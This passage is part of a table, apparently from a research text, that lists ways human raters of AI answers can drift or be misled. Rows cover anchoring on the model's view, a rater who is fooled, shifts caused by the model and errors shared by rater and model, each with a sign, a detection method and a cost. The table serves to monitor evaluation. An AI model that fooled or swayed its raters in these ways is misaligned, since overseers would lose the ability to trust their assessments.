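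| Anchoring on the model's view | More agreement with the model while its view is on the screen | Hiding the model's view for a random share of answers | Low |
| Higher or lower threshold | Frozen answers pass less or more often, but their ranking stays the same | Frozen answers hidden in the queue, plus side-by-side comparisons | Low; about 1,400 ratings per period to notice a five-point change |
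| New weights | Reversals in one direction on pairs that trade one quality for another | Pairs built for the purpose, such as accurate but clumsy against polished but careless | Moderate; the developer has to guess which qualities matter |
| A rater who is fooled | Approval that disappears on a closer look | A second reading with more time, sources or tools | High for each answer |
| Any shift caused by the model | Raters of different models come to disagree about a third model's answers | Random assignment of new raters to models for several months | High; two groups of raters and a long wait |
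| Informed shift, as opposed to imitative | New verdicts predict results better than the old ones did | Delayed ratings, with the outcome shown for a random half | High and slow; impossible where there is no outcome |
| New aims | The new preference survives full knowledge of the results | Interviews, and criteria agreed before exposure | Moderate, but someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable |
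| An error that rater and model share | None in ordinary ratings | A search for answers that raters approve and an independent check rejects | High; computing power and specialists |
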